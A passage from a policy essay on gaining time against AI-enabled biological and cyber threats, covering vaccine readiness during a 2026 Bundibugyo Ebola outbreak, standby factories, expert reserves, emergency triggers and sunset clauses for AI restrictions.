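| A patch that hosting companies install | 2 days | about 2 | unnecessary |
| Respirators from spare production lines | 2 months | 4 | unnecessary, but there is no slack |
| Outside experts hired under current federal rules | 3 to 6 months | 5 to 8 | decisive |
| A new factory, to its opening | 15 months | 17 | 5 months too short |
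| A new factory, to full output | 36 months | 38 | 26 months too short |

The hiring times come from the Institute for Law & AI, and the other times come from cases since 2020 and Ford's wartime bomber plant. If restrictions delayed the harm by only three months, it would come in month 7. The fastest hires would still be in time, but the slowest would be a month late.

Preparation can matter more than restrictions, since respirators arrive in time from spare production lines but not from a new factory. Faster decisions also help, because cutting a month from the recognition lag gains as much time as a month of restrictions, without keeping useful models from anyone.

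Even if restrictions don't last long enough to deploy one defense, officials can use the time to deploy another. Eight more months would not be enough to finish a new respirator factory, but 3M alone could make about 800 million respirators at its 2020 rate of about 100 million a month.

Limiting access to AI models doesn't slow an engineered virus that is already spreading, although it may prevent a second attack. Restrictions therefore gain time against biological attacks only if officials impose them in response to tests of models, before an outbreak.

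### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have the main medical defenses ready within 100 days of officials declaring a pandemic threat. By then, regulators should have approved rapid tests and authorized a first treatment and a vaccine for emergency use, and manufacturers should be ready to produce the vaccine at scale. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, called the target "not yet achievable in many areas." Over the previous year, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it follows had moved to a later stage of trials.

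An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo soon tested the plan. In May 2026, officials declared an epidemic caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that existing Ebola vaccines target. Scientists at Oxford used the platform behind AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine to take a new vaccine from concept to first volunteer in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, before anyone had received one, according to Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*.

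| Date in 2026 | Event | Confirmed cases in Congo |
|---|---|---|
| May | Officials declare the outbreak | |
| Late July | First volunteer receives the Oxford vaccine | more than 2,500 |
| 13 September | No vaccine for the virus has a license | more than 7,200 |
| October | A large trial begins in Congo with an existing Ebola vaccine | |
| 30 November | The Oxford vaccine enters that trial | more than 12,100 |

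The September count comes from CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the November one from allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

Even counted from 31 May, the 100 days ended on 8 September. By 30 November, about 6,000 people had died and the Oxford vaccine was only starting the trial that would show whether it works. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) reports that it was unclear how long the testing would take.

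Making the Oxford vaccine was fast, but getting it from its first volunteer to the large trial took about four months, almost as long as it took Moderna in 2020. Researchers had to collect early safety data, and then a WHO panel and Congo's regulator had to review the vaccine. Confirmed cases rose by about 9,600 in those four months. Doses already existed, so if the vaccine works, some of those people might have avoided infection.

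Researchers could have done the early trial years before, because scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in 2007 and a first trial in healthy volunteers does not need an outbreak. The Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American nonprofit, did this for Marburg, a related virus, with about $252 million in US contracts that also covered a vaccine for another type of Ebola. When Marburg broke out in Rwanda in 2024, the first doses arrived within nine days of the outbreak being declared, and health workers vaccinated more than 1,700 people, according to St Vincent Times' *Sabin Vaccine Institute Begins Marburg Vaccine Trial in U.S*. In December 2025, the Sabin Vaccine Institute (2025) announced it had sent more than 640 doses to Ethiopia for an outbreak there.

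These doses also went into trials, and Marburg still had no licensed vaccine at the time. About 23% of Rwanda's patients died, compared with a historical average of 50%, but early detection and good care could explain the difference. The earlier work did clearly shorten the time before the first people at risk could be vaccinated.

A ready vaccine candidate can still arrive too late to test. The Sabin Vaccine Institute (2024) reports that its vaccine was the first to arrive during Uganda's 2022 outbreak of another Ebola virus, but the outbreak ended before anyone used it. If regulators approve the trial plan in advance, doctors can start enrolling patients' contacts as soon as they detect the virus.

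### Factories on standby

A standby contract reserves part of a factory's capacity for an emergency. CEPI, the vaccine-funding coalition, wants to secure 1 to 2 billion doses of capacity at manufacturers in different regions under its 2027 to 2031 plan, if donors fund the plan fully (allAfrica, *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*). Spreading the capacity across regions would make an export ban like India's in 2021 less damaging.

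CEPI's five-year plan costs $3.6 billion. In February, it had $1.1 billion of that, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). In September, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million, about a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion (CEPI, 2026).

CEPI cites research that puts average losses from future pandemics above $700 billion a year. Its plan would cost about $0.7 billion a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing 0.1% of those losses. CEPI has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the true losses were a tenth as large, preventing 1% of them would be enough.

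An idle factory costs money and loses its trained workers. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat favors plants that make ordinary medicines between emergencies. Japan is setting up factories that should be able to switch from other biological drugs to emergency vaccines by 2028. Ford's bomber plant and Mesquite showed how long it can take to adapt equipment to a new product. A plant that stays on one platform has much less to change, which helps explain how the Serum Institute could make the Oxford doses in two weeks.

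### Experts and triggers

People can be on standby too. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the US government has too few specialists to handle a crisis such as the theft of a powerful model or a loss of control. Most people who understand such systems work for companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance often takes several months more, and the highest clearances can take over a year.

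The institute's main proposal is a national reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and can join the government within days. It also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, which keep specialists on retainer until the government needs them. It argues that hiring hundreds of them permanently would cost too much and that their knowledge would quickly become outdated.

Even with a reserve, many experts would have conflicts of interest because they own shares in AI companies, and they may not want to sell those shares for a few weeks of public service. Employers may also refuse to release their best people in a crisis, when they need them most. These problems are easier to settle before an emergency.

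Officials can also decide in advance what would start a response. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues proposed plans for specific AI emergencies, with "triggers" that put each plan into effect and regular drills to find its faults. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people who could recognize an AI emergency, and inspectors inside the leading companies. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade propose a fund for detecting biological threats that would release emergency money automatically.

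A trigger shortens the recognition lag because people have already argued about what counts as danger. But it only works if people trust the evidence behind it, and AI tests can mislead. OpenAI's o3 scored high enough on the written virology test to set off many plans, although the later laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Officials could tie cheap steps, such as calling up reservists or ordering masks, to early and uncertain signs, and save expensive ones for stronger evidence.

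### A Warp Speed for cyber defense

Ee and Kraprayoon apply the same idea to software. Their government-backed program would have three tasks, which they call triage, translation and distribution.

**Triage** means choosing whom to help first. One approach is to give better AI tools to cloud and security companies that already protect thousands of customers. The managed hosts' quick response to PHP2Shell supports this. Another is to start where a failure would do the most damage, such as water plants, the power grid and nuclear command systems. The two approaches lead to different choices, because a small water utility may have no outside company managing its controls. Ee and Kraprayoon would also help the makers of widely shared software early, since one flaw in it can expose many organizations.

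**Translation** means turning a powerful model into a tool that a hospital or utility can use safely. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital copies of industrial control systems, so engineers can test tools without risking a working plant. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million to develop tools that automatically find and fix flaws in hospital systems. That is about $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, and it doesn't cover installing the tools everywhere. Ee and Kraprayoon also want the government to promise to buy tools that work well enough, much as it promised to buy Pfizer's vaccine.

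**Distribution** means getting the tools working in places that have no one to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon would send engineers to work alongside local staff, perhaps through a national service program. This is likely to be the slowest task, because engineers have to learn each site's old equipment. Warp Speed also struggled with distribution.

CSIS cautions that AI defense tools have done best in pilots and other controlled settings. Some may work less well in real hospitals, so a distribution program should test them at a few sites before expanding to the rest.

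### How readiness decays

Preparations can disappear faster than they were built. In August 2025, BARDA, the US agency that funds emergency medicines, ended 22 mRNA research projects. Officials valued the cuts at $500 million, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the contracts' maximum value rather than money already on its way to researchers. The government also canceled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. CEPI replaced part of that with $54.3 million for late-stage development, according to Business Standard.

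A year later, Moderna's mRNA vaccine became the second candidate designed for Bundibugyo, with up to $58.5 million from CEPI, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). The mRNA platform had survived the cuts, and nobody has shown that they delayed this vaccine. But American developers have 72% of the mRNA candidates in human trials worldwide, so other countries would find it hard to make up for further cuts.

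The decline began before 2025. Research funding for Covid-19 fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for other priority diseases fell by 29%. Spending on H5N1 bird flu was about $50 million, close to what the world spent on SARS and MERS before Covid-19, although H5N1 was already spreading among American cattle. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027, and several other bodies that monitor pandemic preparations end between 2026 and 2028.

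Cyber defense has the same problem. CISA lost staff and faced proposed budget cuts just as AI systems began finding flaws faster than people could fix them. CSIS wants CISA to design a national system for tracking breaches, which would need experienced staff. Congress could restore the money in one vote, but new employees would take months to hire and longer to learn which utilities need the most help.

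Preparations last better when people also use them in ordinary years, as with factories that make everyday medicines. Governments may also have an economic reason to fund resilience when no crisis is in sight. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become common. He argues that a country that gets advanced AI later but loses less to accidents could end up ahead of the country that got it first, though his case rests on hypothetical scenarios.

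### Complacency and emergency powers

Critics of the mobilization argument worry that it will make governments complacent. A minister who wants to close a vaccine program can point out that scientists produced a vaccine in 11 months in 2020, and leave out the decades of earlier research. Spending did fall after 2020, as these critics would predict, but the cuts had other causes, including tight budgets, a US health secretary who has long promoted anti-vaccine views, and fading memories of the pandemic. There is no record of officials defending a cut by saying that they could catch up later. It is clearer that the vaccine's success did not protect the programs behind it from cuts.

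People who trust in mobilization can reply that it is also dangerous to believe defenses will always be slow, because officials who think so can justify emergency powers that never end. A government could restrict AI models until hospitals are secure, then underfund hospital security and keep the powers. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Broad control over AI could also let a government decide which companies compete and who may use the best tools.

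So far, governments have let preparations lapse more readily than they have held on to AI restrictions. The ban on Mythos lasted weeks, while the cuts to vaccine research and CISA still have effects. But a lasting power over AI might be harder to reverse than a budget cut, so the reply deserves an answer before the next emergency.

The Secretariat wants every trigger to come with "off-ramps," agreed ways to end the response. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring each emergency restriction to name the defense it is gaining time for and the date by which that defense should be ready. The restriction would then expire unless legislators voted to renew it. If the defense needs ten years and the restriction can hold for only eight months, the government is in effect asking for a permanent rule and should have to pass it as an ordinary law.
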